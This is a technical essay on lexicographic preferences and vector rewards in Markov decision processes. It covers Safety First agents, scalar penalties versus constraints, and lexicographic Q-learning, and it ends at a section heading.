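The reward for an event e is the change it makes to the zero of the utility scale, and the discount factor γ(e) is the change it makes to the unit. This is the main result for memoryless preferences in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022). The argument doesn't require γ(e) to be below 1, so an event can also make the future matter more.

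The same argument works without continuity if the agent has a lexicographic utility u with finitely many levels. Let d be the smallest number of levels that will do. Then v is another lexicographic utility for the same preferences, with the same number of levels. By Hausner's uniqueness result, the two are related by a lower-triangular matrix with positive entries on the diagonal, plus a vector. If we call the matrix Γ(e) and the vector r(e), we get

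u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

If e is terminal, then v is the same for every τ, and Γ(e) is the zero matrix. Since the empty sequence has utility 0, the reward r(e) is the utility of e on its own.

With two levels, the equation becomes

u₁(e·τ) = r₁(e) + a·u₁(τ),

u₂(e·τ) = r₂(e) + c·u₁(τ) + b·u₂(τ),

where a and b are positive and c can be any number. Each level has its own discount factor. A company that cares first about accidents and then about profits could discount accidents by 1% a year (a = 0.99) and profits by 20% (b = 0.8). The first equation has no term in u₂, because future profits would otherwise affect how the company compares accidents.

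The number c is harder to interpret. It adds a multiple of the future's first-level utility to the second level, which seems odd if the two aims are separate. But adding any multiple of u₁ to u₂ leaves every preference unchanged. Replacing u₂ with u₂ + k·u₁ changes c to c + k(a − b), so if a and b differ, some k makes c zero for this event. Another event may require a different k, and then no choice of u₂ makes c zero for every event.

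### How many levels?

According to the preprint's general theorem, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness if and only if this equation holds for some finite number of levels. The equation does imply these axioms. Putting e in front of two lotteries either makes their vectors equal or multiplies the difference between them by Γ(e), and this multiplication never changes the sign of the difference's first nonzero entry. The converse is false because the axioms don't guarantee that finitely many levels are enough.

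Hausner's theorem gives at most n − 1 levels when there are n outcomes. Here the outcomes are sequences, and even a single event e produces infinitely many of them: the empty sequence, e, e·e, e·e·e and so on. Blume and colleagues warned in 1989 that infinitely many outcomes may require infinitely many levels unless we add an axiom.

For a counterexample, suppose that the only event is living for another year, and that the agent puts any gain in the chance of a longer life ahead of the chances of shorter ones. To compare two lotteries over lifespans, the agent finds the longest lifespan whose probability differs between them and chooses the lottery that makes it more likely. It therefore prefers a one-in-a-million chance of living three years, with immediate death otherwise, to living two years for certain.

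These preferences have the same structure as the endless list of prizes, so they satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and no finite number of levels can represent them. They are also memoryless. Adding a year at the start lengthens every lifespan by one year, so a 30% chance of two years becomes a 30% chance of three. The longest lifespan on which two lotteries differ also increases by one year, and the same lottery still makes it more likely, so the preference between them stays the same. These preferences therefore satisfy all four axioms, but the theorem's conclusion is false for them.

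A large multiplier can reproduce only some of this agent's choices. If there is one level, with a reward of 1 and γ(e) = 1000, then one, two and three years have utilities of 1, 1,001 and 1,001,001. An agent with these utilities would give up one certain year for a one-in-a-thousand chance of two, but not for a one-in-a-million chance, which the agent in the counterexample would accept.

An agent can need infinitely many levels even when one level is most important. Russell's stronger independence axiom rules out hierarchies with no most important level, and a cautious version of the agent satisfies it but still needs infinitely many levels. This version first minimises the chance of dying immediately, then the chance of living exactly one year, then exactly two, and so on. If pₙ is the chance of living exactly n years, its vector is (−p₀, −p₁, −p₂, …). Adding a year at the start moves each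 probability one place to the right and puts a zero in front. The first place where two lotteries differ also moves one place to the right, so the preference between them stays the same.

In both examples the event moves differences from one level to another. For the cautious agent, the step from no years to one is infinitely more important than the step from one year to two. Adding a year beforehand turns the first step into the second, so it becomes the less important one. A matrix with a positive diagonal can't do this, because it keeps the most important difference between two lotteries at the same level. No other order-preserving rule can do it either if there are finitely many levels, because shifting them all down by one would require another level below the last.

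Temporal γ-indifference removes the problem if there are finitely many kinds of event. The proof that this axiom gives a Markov reward works for vectors as well as numbers, because Hausner's theorem gives indifferent lotteries the same vector, however many levels there are. The result is

u(e·τ) = r(e) + γu(τ),

with the same discount factor at every level. Every utility is therefore a discounted sum of the reward vectors of single events. If there are m kinds of event, these sums lie in a space of at most m dimensions, so at most m levels are enough. The same argument works if γ depends on the event. A finite MDP has only finitely many possible transitions, so the preprint's theorem for discounted vector rewards holds there without any change.

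The agent in the counterexample violates temporal γ-indifference. With γ = 1, the axiom requires a fair coin toss between two years and none to be as good as one year for certain. But this agent prefers the toss, and would prefer even a far smaller chance of two years to the certain year. The axiom is no longer enough when there are infinitely many kinds of event, because each harm in the endless list could then be a separate event with its own level.

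If we don't want to assume temporal γ-indifference, we can either add Nakamura's axiom for finitely many levels to the general theorem or make an assumption about the agent's top priority.

### Safety First

In Shakerinava and colleagues' main example, one outcome is unsafe and all others are safe. Under their Safety First axiom, the agent always prefers the lottery with the lower probability of the unsafe outcome. They suggest that an AI system's primary objective might be to stay inside a sandbox, an environment from which it can't affect the outside world. Leaving the sandbox would then be the unsafe outcome, and the system's other work would determine its preferences among the safe ones.

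This generalises the disaster example to any number of safe outcomes. Completeness, transitivity and independence hold for all lotteries, and continuity holds for lotteries over safe outcomes alone. The agent must also prefer some safe outcome to another, because if it were indifferent between all of them, the probability of safety would be a linear utility and a scalar reward would be enough.

Under these assumptions, two levels are necessary and sufficient. The proof splits each lottery into α, the probability that the outcome is safe, and p, the lottery given that the outcome is safe. For example, suppose a lottery gives the unsafe outcome with probability 1/3, a safe outcome x with probability 1/2 and a safe outcome y with probability 1/6. Then α is 2/3, and p gives x with probability 3/4 and y with probability 1/4.

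If two lotteries have different values of α, Safety First determines which one the agent prefers. If they have the same positive α, they have the same chance of the unsafe outcome, so by independence the agent compares only what happens otherwise. Those comparisons satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a linear utility u′ represents them. We can then give each safe outcome the vector (0, u′) and the unsafe outcome the vector (−1, 0). One component is not enough, because two safe outcomes of different value and the unsafe outcome form the disaster example.

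Herzberg had already deduced a similar theorem from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. What Shakerinava and colleagues add is the extension to sequences of events.

The expected vector of a lottery is

(α − 1, α × u′(p)).

The second entry is the probability of safety, α, times the expected utility given safety. If x has utility 4 and y has utility 8 in the example, the expected utility given safety is 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 8 = 5, so the second entry is 2/3 × 5, or about 3.33. The preprint describes this entry as the expected utility given safety, which leaves out the factor α.

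The omission makes no difference when the agent compares two equally safe lotteries, because both have the same α. But it matters when we calculate with mixtures, because only the product of α and the expected utility given safety is a linear utility. Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose between a safe outcome worth 0 and a gamble that is safe half the time and worth 8 if it is. The expected utilities given safety are 0 and 8, which average 4. But the mixture is safe with probability 0.75, and its expected utility given safety is only about 2.67, because the valuable half is less likely to be safe. Multiplying each option's expected utility given safety by its α gives 0 and 4, and their average, 2, is the correct second entry for the mixture.

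### Reward before a disaster

For sequences, Safety First and memorylessness together determine most of the matrix. An unsafe sequence must have the vector (−1, 0), and a safe sequence must have a vector of the form (0, x).

If an unsafe sequence follows e, the equation gives r(e) minus the first column of Γ(e). Its first entry must be −1 or 0. Since r₁(e) is also −1 or 0 and the top diagonal entry is positive, the only possibility is that r₁(e) is 0 and the diagonal entry is exactly 1. The sequence as a whole is then unsafe, so its second entry must be 0, and this makes the lower-left entry equal to the second-level reward. If we now write r(e) for that reward alone, a number, then Γ(e) has rows (1, 0) and (r(e), γ(e)). The equations are

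u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ),

u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ).

They also hold on average when a lottery over what comes next replaces τ. Then 1 + u₁ is the probability that the future is safe, and the agent multiplies its present reward by that probability.

For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 2 and then faces a 10% chance of the unsafe outcome, with no further reward. The lottery over what comes next has the vector (−0.1, 0). Putting the reward in front gives

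(−0.1, 0.9 × 2) = (−0.1, 1.8).

We can check this by averaging over complete runs. One run in ten is unsafe and has the vector (−1, 0), and the others have (0, 2), so the average is (−0.1, 1.8). If safe runs also bring a further utility of 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the second entry becomes 1.8 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.85. This is again the utility of a safe run, 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, multiplied by the 0.9 probability that a run is safe.

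Because all unsafe sequences are treated as equally bad, the reward of 2 does not count if the disaster happens, even though the agent received it beforehand. An agent that counts disasters and good transitions separately, like the one in the many-step disaster example, can rank policies differently. Suppose two plans each carry a 10% risk of disaster. One gives a reward of 2 if the agent gets past the danger, and the other gives 1.9 before the danger arises. Without discounting, the separate counts give second entries of 1.8 and 1.9, so that agent chooses the early reward. Under Safety First, the second entries are 1.8 and 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, so the agent chooses the later reward.

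Both kinds of preference are lexicographic and memoryless, and "safety first" doesn't clearly mean one rather than the other. If the disaster is the agent's own death, many people would say the good years before it still count for something, but if the disaster is the loss of everything the agent was working for, the earlier gains may be worthless.

The Safety First agent also violates temporal γ-indifference for every discount factor if some nonterminal event has a nonzero reward. Suppose γ = 1 and an event has a reward of 2. One coin toss leads either to the event followed by disaster or to nothing. Another leads either to the event alone or to immediate disaster. Temporal γ-indifference requires the two tosses to be equally good. Both are safe half the time, but only the second gives the reward when the outcome is safe. Their vectors are therefore (−0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1), and the agent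 prefers the second. If the axiom holds for lotteries over safe sequences, the second level still has a fixed discount factor, no greater than 1.

The r(e) in the lower-left corner is an example of a c that we usually can't remove. If every event brought a reward of 2 and γ were 0.9, we could remove it by giving disaster a second-level utility of 20 instead of 0. An endless series of rewards of 2 is worth 20, so adding one more in front would leave the value at 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, and the lower-left entry would be zero. But if another event brought a reward of 3, disaster would need a utility of 30 for that event's entry to be zero, so no single utility would work for both events.

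### Does an optimal policy exist?

In an ordinary finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, some policy is optimal from every starting state and is both stationary (its choice depends only on the current state) and deterministic (it never randomises). Csaba Szepesvári's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* (2023) present this as the central result of planning in MDPs. To find such a policy, we calculate for each state and action the best expected return the agent can get by taking that action now. A greedy policy always takes an action with the highest value, and by the theorem, greedy policies are optimal.

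Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic MDP, which uses vectors in place of numbers, also has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state if every diagonal entry of every Γ(e) is below 1. But in constrained MDPs, the agent may have to randomise, and the best stationary policy may depend on the starting state.

The proof handles one level at a time. The first level doesn't depend on those below it, so it is an ordinary MDP. We delete every action that isn't greedy for that level. All remaining policies achieve the same first-level value from any given state, so the term c·u₁ in the second level no longer depends on what the agent does later. We can treat that term as part of the reward, which makes the second level an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. The same step works for each later level.

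But under Safety First, the top diagonal entry is 1 for every nonterminal event, so the preprint's theorem doesn't cover the preprint's main example. The abstract of the conference version repeats the claim that optimal policies keep many desirable properties of the scalar case, without mentioning a condition on the diagonal.

We can't fix this by discounting safety slightly. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a certain disaster after 500 steps would count only about 0.66% as much as an immediate one. The agent would then prefer it to a 1% chance of disaster now, which violates Safety First.

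Nor can we simply drop the assumption. Suppose an agent wants above all to reach a goal, with no discounting at that level, and cares about comfort only to break ties. At each step it can wait, which brings a comfort reward of 1, or go, which takes it straight to the goal and ends the run. Comfort has a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent waits n times and then goes, it reaches the goal for certain, and its vector is

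(1, 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)).

Waiting 10 times gives a second entry of about 6.5, and waiting 50 times gives about 9.9. Waiting once more before going is always better, but waiting forever gives (0, 10), which is worse than going immediately. So this agent has no optimal policy, even if it can randomise or remember how long it has waited.

The scalar theory of undiscounted problems has the same difficulty. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* deals with reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost. A discount factor below 1 shrinks any error in estimates of future value with each update, so repeated updates converge to the right answer. In shortest path problems, updates are guaranteed to shrink errors only if all policies are proper, meaning that they eventually reach the goal with probability one. A policy of always waiting is not proper. Under suitable assumptions an optimal policy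 still exists, but proving this requires a separate argument.

There is such an argument for safety. Let m(s) be the agent's lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. The risk of an action is the expected value of m at the next state. Then m(s) is the lowest risk among the actions available in s, and we keep only the actions that have this risk.

Any policy that uses only these actions is as safe as possible. The expected value of m stays the same at each step, because each action we kept has a risk equal to the current m, so after n steps it is still m(s). Unsafe states have m = 1 and m is never negative, so the probability that the agent has reached an unsafe state within n steps is at most m(s). This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching one is also at most m(s), and by the definition of m it can't be lower. A policy that has some chance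 of taking a deleted action has a higher total risk, and no later action can bring that risk back down.

Once the agent reaches a state s′, its probability of staying safe is 1 − m(s′), whichever of the remaining actions it takes. At the second level, a reward r for a transition to s′ therefore adds a fixed amount, r × (1 − m(s′)), to the second entry before discounting, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP with fewer actions and adjusted rewards. If its discount factors are below 1, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every state. So the preprint's conclusion holds for the Safety First agent, as long as it discounts rewards at the second level.

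Suppose the agent has three actions. Action X gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the lowest possible risk is 10%. Action Y has an immediate 10% risk and otherwise gives a reward of 1.9 and ends the run safely. Action Z has an 11% risk and otherwise gives a reward of 100. The agent rules out Z because its risk is higher, even though its second entry would be 89. If there are no later rewards, X has a second entry of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and Y has 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, so the agent chooses X.

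The argument works for avoiding a disaster but not for reaching a goal, because an agent can avoid a disaster by putting it off forever but can't reach a goal that way. In the waiting example, each wait leaves the best achievable chance of reaching the goal at 1, so waiting never looks like a mistake at the first level. The bound after n steps still holds, but it shows only that the chance of having reached the goal is at most 1, which doesn't help an agent that wants this chance to be high.

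## Can a large penalty or a constraint replace strict priority?

No scalar reward reproduces all the preferences of an agent that puts safety strictly first. But if a designer only needs the agent to choose the right policy in one environment with finitely many states and actions, a scalar reward with a large enough penalty is enough. The same penalty can fail in another environment, and even where it leads to the right choice, it ranks some other policies wrongly. A designer can instead cap the risk, as constrained MDPs do, but the agent's preferences can then violate independence as well as continuity.

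### How large does the penalty have to be?

Suppose a finite MDP has a fixed starting state and two objectives, with rewards r₁ and r₂, and the first objective has strict priority. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns for these rewards, with the same discount factor, below 1. If we give the first objective a weight w, the weighted sum wJ₁ + J₂ is the expected return for the single scalar reward wr₁ + r₂.

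As we saw in the previous section, some deterministic stationary policy π* is lexicographically best. There are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Among those with a lower J₁ than π*, let δ be the smallest amount by which any of them falls short of π* on J₁, and let D be the largest amount by which any of them exceeds π* on J₂. Then π* maximises the weighted sum for every positive weight

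w > D/δ.

No other deterministic policy can have a higher weighted sum than π*. If a policy does worse on the first objective, it loses at least wδ there and gains at most D on the second, so its weighted sum is lower. If it ties on the first objective, it can't do better on the second, because π* is lexicographically best. Policies that randomise or remember the past can't do better either, because the weighted sum is an ordinary scalar objective, which some deterministic stationary policy always maximises.

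In the disaster example, J₁ is minus the probability of disaster and J₂ is the probability of the good outcome. For options A and B, D/δ is 0.999/0.001 = 999, the same break-even penalty as before. If A's chance of disaster is one in a million, D/δ rises to 999,999.

D/δ is often larger than necessary, because it may combine one policy's loss with another's gain. Suppose one alternative to π* raises the risk by 0.001 and gains 0.1, while another raises it by 0.5 and gains 0.9. Then D/δ is 900, but any weight above 100 is enough, since the two policies' ratios of gain to loss are 100 and 1.8.

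The proof requires both objectives to have the same discount factor. If they differ, the weighted sum is generally not the expected return of any Markov reward with a fixed discount factor. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Pitis and colleagues that an agent maximising a sum of returns with different discount factors may need a policy that changes over time.

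A simpler way to make a given deterministic stationary policy optimal, as Skalse and Abate point out, is to give the actions it chooses a reward of 0 and all other actions a reward of −1. But we must already know the policy to do this, whereas the weighted sum requires only bounds on D and δ.

Even those bounds can be hard to find. Skalse and Abate note that approximating a lexicographic objective with weights requires some prior knowledge of the highest achievable value of each objective. This helps with D but not with δ, which can be tiny even in a small MDP. Suppose an action leads to disaster only if 50 fair coins in a row land heads. An MDP with about 50 states can describe this, but the risk is 1 in 2⁵⁰, so the penalty may have to exceed 10¹⁵. Much larger penalties can cause rounding errors. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶, so a difference of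 1 in the second objective is lost.

### One penalty for all environments

A designer who doesn't know the environment can't calculate D or δ, and any fixed penalty is too small if the chance of disaster is low enough. A penalty can also be too small because the gain is large. Suppose accepting a 0.1% risk brings a reward of 1 at every later step rather than once. With a discount factor of 0.99, those rewards are worth 100, so the penalty must exceed 0.999 × 100/0.001 = 99,900.

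A large penalty can also fail when the disaster is far in the future, because discounting shrinks it. With the same discount factor, a penalty of a million for a disaster that is certain to happen 1,375 steps from now counts for slightly less than an immediate reward of 1.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. They argue for vector rewards because they think a reward should express the same preferences in every environment.

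### Ranking the other policies

In a complex environment, learning algorithms often don't find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the policies they do find. For this reason, Skalse and Abate define a task as a ranking of all policies, including those that randomise. By this standard, a weighted sum fails to reproduce strict priority even in a single finite MDP.

Suppose the agent can choose A, B or C from the disaster example, where C has the same 0.1% risk as A but gives plain otherwise. With a penalty of 2,000, B scores 0, A scores 0.999 − 2 = −1.001 and C scores −2, which is the correct order. A policy that chooses C nine times out of ten and B otherwise has a risk of only 0.09%, so an agent that puts safety first prefers it to A. But the policy scores −1.8, which is lower than A's score.

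A larger penalty corrects this comparison but gets others wrong. With a penalty of a million, A scores 0.999 − 1,000 = −999.001. A policy that chooses C with probability 0.9995 and B otherwise has a slightly lower risk than A but a lower score, −999.5. For any penalty, choosing B with a small enough probability and C otherwise gives a policy that is safer than A but scores lower.

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about any policy ranking that depends only on the expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. If the expected return of some scalar Markov reward gives the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. Combining the rewards nonlinearly at each step therefore can't represent any such ranking that a weighted sum can't.

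The proof represents each policy as a vector of how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. Every expected return is a linear function of this vector. If a scalar reward ranks policies by J₁ and J₂ alone, its expected return can't change unless J₁ or J₂ changes. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of J₁ and J₂ plus a constant. Skalse and Abate rely on a lemma that the set of these vectors is open, meaning it contains none of its boundary points. The lemma is false because the vectors of deterministic policies lie on the boundary. But the proof only needs one vector in the interior, so the theorem still holds.

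The paper compares the result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose an expected utility function represents a group's preferences, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each member's expected utility is the same under both. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

A weighted sum of two objectives can reproduce a lexicographic ranking only in MDPs where the second objective never matters, because it either ranks all policies equally or ranks them in the same order as the first objective or in exactly the reverse order. Otherwise, giving the second objective zero weight leaves ties on the first unbroken, and with any other weight, a gain on the second objective can outweigh a small enough loss on the first.

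In a finite MDP, there is always some weight that makes the lexicographically best policy optimal. According to Vamplew and colleagues, weighted sums can miss compromises in concave parts of the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The lexicographic optimum avoids this problem because it is at one end of the front.

### A continuum of actions

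If the agent has infinitely many actions, there may be no smallest loss δ, and then no weight may be large enough. Suppose the agent chooses a number x between −1 and 1, and its two objectives are

−x² and x.

The first objective is highest at x = 0, and only there, so an agent that gives it strict priority chooses 0. An agent that maximises the weighted sum −λx² + x instead chooses

x = 1/(2λ)

for every λ of at least ½. It chooses 0.1 if λ is 5 and 0.001 if λ is 500, but it never chooses 0. Near zero, a small x costs only x² on the first objective and gains x on the second. The ratio of gain to loss is 1/x, which has no upper limit.

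With λ = 500, the agent loses only 0.001² = 0.000001 on the first objective. This approximation would be close enough in many applications, although the agent still chooses a different action from the one strict priority requires.

Not every continuum causes this problem. If the first objective is −|x| instead of −x², any weight above 1 makes the agent choose exactly 0, because the loss in the first objective is then proportional to the gain in the second. A large enough weight also works for randomised policies in a finite MDP, even though there are infinitely many of them, because their gains and losses are averages of those of the deterministic policies.

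### When a score reverses the priorities

Even with finitely many outcomes, a badly designed score can reward an agent for neglecting its priorities. *EvoIdeator* (2026), by researchers at Huawei and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write research proposals. A second language model judges each proposal on nine yes-or-no criteria. The five primary criteria are grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risks and a sound method. The four secondary criteria are layout, writing, innovation and length.

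The researchers call their reward lexicographic and write that it "strictly prioritizes scientific rigor". If a proposal meets p primary criteria and s secondary ones, the reward is p when p is at least 4, and p + s otherwise. This rule does not put the primary criteria first. The table compares it with the weighted sum 5p + s, which does.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | EvoIdeator reward | 5p + s |
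|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Proposals that fail two primary criteria and meet all the secondary ones earn the highest possible reward, 7. Correcting one of the two failures lowers the reward to 4, and a perfect proposal earns only 5. The formula is probably not a misprint, because the researchers' written explanation matches it. They wanted to stop secondary criteria from diluting the reward once a proposal met nearly all the primary ones, and to encourage progress on all nine criteria early in training. But they added nothing to make up for the secondary points they removed.

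The trained model did well on several primary criteria and less well on innovation and length, which the researchers attribute to the priorities in the reward. Their test results give little support for this. When a proposal meets fewer than four primary criteria, the rule counts how many of the nine criteria it meets, without any priority. A proposal that meets four can miss at most one primary criterion, so it must meet at least one of any two. Only 6% of the trained model's first drafts met the criterion for a clear problem and 3% met the one for risks, so at most 9% could have met four. After one round of feedback, 31% of proposals met the feasibility criterion and 35% the one for risks, so at least a third still fell below four. The tests used a different judge from training, so the proportions in training may have been different.

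The weighted sum 5p + s ranks every pair of proposals correctly because the secondary criteria together are worth at most 4 points, less than a single primary criterion. However, training maximises the average reward. Suppose the model can meet one more secondary criterion in every proposal by failing one more primary criterion in every tenth proposal. Its average reward then rises by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so training would encourage this. With a weight of 100 instead of 5, training would still encourage it if the model failed one more primary criterion in fewer than one proposal in a hundred.

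### Limits instead of penalties

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one expected return subject to bounds on others. In the disaster example, a designer might have the agent maximise the chance of the good outcome while keeping the chance of disaster at or below 0.1%. Option A is within this limit, so the agent chooses A, whereas an agent that puts safety first chooses B. The constrained agent has no reason to reduce the risk further once it is within the limit.

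A constraint can produce the lexicographic optimum if we first calculate the lowest achievable risk and then use it as the limit. No policy can satisfy a lower limit, and if we set a higher one, the agent takes additional risk whenever this brings more reward.

Bowling and colleagues use an agent that goes left (L) or right (R) twice to show that a constraint can make preferences violate independence. In this version of their example, which uses new numbers, the agent wants the highest expected base reward, provided that its expected secondary reward is at least zero. It prefers any lottery that satisfies this constraint to any that doesn't.

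| History | Base reward | Secondary reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 10 | −2 |
| RL | 2 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 2 |

Let X be a fair coin toss between RL and RR, which has an average base reward of 1 and an average secondary reward of 1. X satisfies the constraint and LL doesn't, so the agent prefers X to LL. Mixing X half and half with RR gives an average base reward of 0.5 and an average secondary reward of 1.5, while mixing LL with RR in the same proportions gives 5 and 0. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, because RR has enough extra secondary reward to make up for LL's shortfall. The agent now prefers the mixture with LL, which has the higher base reward. This reversal violates independence, and the animal that prefers a coin toss between foraging and resting violates it in the same way.

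Continuity fails too. Let Y be a fair coin toss between LL and RR, with average rewards of 5 and 0. The agent prefers Y to RL and RL to LL. Mixing any amount of LL into Y lowers the expected secondary reward below zero, which makes the mixture worse than RL, so no mixture of Y and LL is exactly as good as RL.

Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion about continuity, but their example is faulty. They assume that RR violates the constraint, although RR must satisfy it in their example about independence. They also look for a mixture of the middle and worst options that is as good as the best, but the continuity axiom concerns mixtures of the best and worst.

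### Random choices and starting states

Constrained agents may need to randomise. The agent in the last example prefers the coin toss Y to LL, RL and RR. By contrast, an agent that satisfies independence never needs to toss a coin, because it never prefers a mixture of two options to both of them.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example in which the best policy also depends on where the agent is likely to start. The example has two states, left and right. An agent on the right stays there and gets a base reward of 1 and a secondary reward of 1. An agent on the left can stay and get 0 for both, or move right and get a base reward of 1 and a secondary reward of −1. Only the first step counts, and the expected secondary reward must be at least zero.

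Suppose the agent starts on the left 75% of the time, and let q be the probability that it moves when it is there. The two expected rewards are

base: 0.25 + 0.75q,

secondary: 0.25 − 0.75q.

The constraint limits q to at most ⅓, so the best policy moves one time in three and has an expected base reward of 0.5. Without randomising, the agent would have to stay on the left every time and get only 0.25. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, the best q rises to ⅔, and if it always starts there, q must be 0.

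The agent's best action on the left therefore depends on how likely it was to start on the right, even though it is already on the left when it chooses. The constraint applies to the average over all starting states, so runs that begin on the right can offset violations in other runs. If the secondary reward had strict priority instead, an agent on the left would always stay there, however likely it was to start on the right.

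For a fixed distribution over starting states, if at least one policy satisfies the constraints, some stationary policy is optimal, and linear programming can find it. Szepesvári credits these general results to Eitan Altman's book on constrained MDPs.

Random behaviour can be hard to defend. Szepesvári mentions accountability in autonomous driving and websites that would show customers different things at random. Requiring deterministic stationary policies makes the problem much harder. According to a result he credits to Eugene Feinberg, even deciding whether any such policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in all cases.

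The proof uses the problem of finding a tour of a network, which is a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Treat the points as states and the links as actions, and give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it leaves the starting point. If there are N points, a policy that follows a tour has a return of 1/(1 − γᴺ). A deterministic policy has this return only if it first comes back to the start after N steps, which means it has visited every point once. Two constraints can require exactly this return, so a fast way to decide whether any deterministic policy satisfies them would also be a fast way to decide whether a tour exists.

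A penalty can't fully replace a constraint either. The natural choice for the penalty weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much base reward the agent would gain if we relaxed the constraint slightly. But in the two-state example, no value of λ makes the correct policy, moving one time in three, the only optimal one. Moving right from the left state earns 1 − λ in total and staying earns 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 it is indifferent, so the correct policy is optimal, but so is always moving, which violates the constraint when the agent starts on the left 75% of the time.

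*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that stationary reward functions can't express a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a ranking that orders policies by J₁ below a threshold and by J₂ above it. No scalar Markov reward gives this ranking unless the two objectives are equivalent or the threshold makes one of them irrelevant.

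### Three methods on one problem

Shakerinava and colleagues compare penalties, constraints and lexicographic optimisation for finding a short path to a target on the far side of an unsafe region. Risk is the length of the path inside the region. The lexicographic optimum and the shortest path under a risk limit of zero both go around the region. A limit above zero allows a shortcut through it.

They write that a penalty also leads the agent through the region, but this depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the region is round and the penalty is proportional to the distance travelled inside it. Going around the edge is at most π/2, or about 1.57, times as long as cutting straight across. If each metre inside the region is penalised as much as an extra 0.6 metres of path, the agent stays outside. A finite weight is therefore enough in this continuum too.

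Suppose a robot can choose among three routes: a detour that takes 20 minutes with no risk of an accident, a path along the edge of a danger zone that takes 12 minutes with a 1% risk, and a path straight through that takes 8 minutes with a 4% risk. With a penalty of 1,000 minutes per accident, the expected totals are 20, 22 and 48 minutes, so the robot takes the detour. Any penalty above 800 minutes gives the same result, because the edge route saves 8 minutes but adds a 1% risk.

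Now suppose a leak gives the detour a 0.5% risk, and a bypass later opens that has no risk but takes 600 minutes. The methods respond differently to these changes.

| Method | Original routes | Detour has a 0.5% risk | Bypass also available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1,000 minutes | Detour | Edge | Edge |
| Risk of at most 2% | Edge ⅔, straight ⅓ | Edge ⅔, straight ⅓ | Edge ⅔, straight ⅓ |
| No risk allowed | Detour | No route | Bypass |
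| Strict priority for safety | Detour | Detour | Bypass |

After the leak, the detour costs 20 + 5 = 25 and the edge route still costs 22, so the robot with the penalty switches to the edge route, which has twice the detour's risk. A penalty above 1,600 would have kept it on the detour. With a 2% limit, the robot goes straight through on a third of its trips, which brings its average risk to exactly 2% and its average time to 10 minutes and 40 seconds. Changes to the detour don't affect this robot. A limit of zero leaves the robot with no permitted route after the leak, whereas strict priority still selects the safest route.

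Once the bypass opens, a robot that follows strict priority takes a ten-hour journey to avoid a 0.5% risk of an accident. If the accident would only scratch the bumper, a finite penalty describes the owner's preferences better.

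## Can an agent learn to follow strict priorities?

An algorithm can find the lexicographically best policy for a small MDP if it is given every probability and reward. A learning agent has only estimates, and these almost never tie exactly, so its lower priorities may never affect its choices. The usual remedy is to treat near-ties as ties, but then the agent's preferences are no longer lexicographic.

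### One objective at a time

The standard way to solve an ordinary MDP is value iteration. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. We start with a guess for each Q(s, a), then repeatedly replace each guess with the action's expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. If γ is below 1, the guesses converge to the right values.

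Lexicographic value iteration implements the construction in the earlier proof that an optimal policy exists. It computes Q₁, keeps only the actions with the highest Q₁ in each state, and then repeats both steps for Q₂ and each lower objective, using only the actions that remain.

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities. Q-learning does without them by having the agent try actions and adjust its estimates after each one. In 1998, Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári published a lexicographic version, which Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a special case of their own method. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward rᵢ for objective i and arrives in state s′. It then updates its estimate to

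Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γᵢ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1, and the maximum covers only the actions a′ that are best for all higher-priority objectives.

Suppose that in s′ the safest action is worth 1 at the second level and a riskier one is worth 100. If α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, the old estimate is 0 and there is no immediate reward, the update gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. Without the restriction, the riskier action would count and the update would give 9. The agent would then head for s′ for a reward it wouldn't collect, because it would choose the safest action there.

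### Estimates rarely tie

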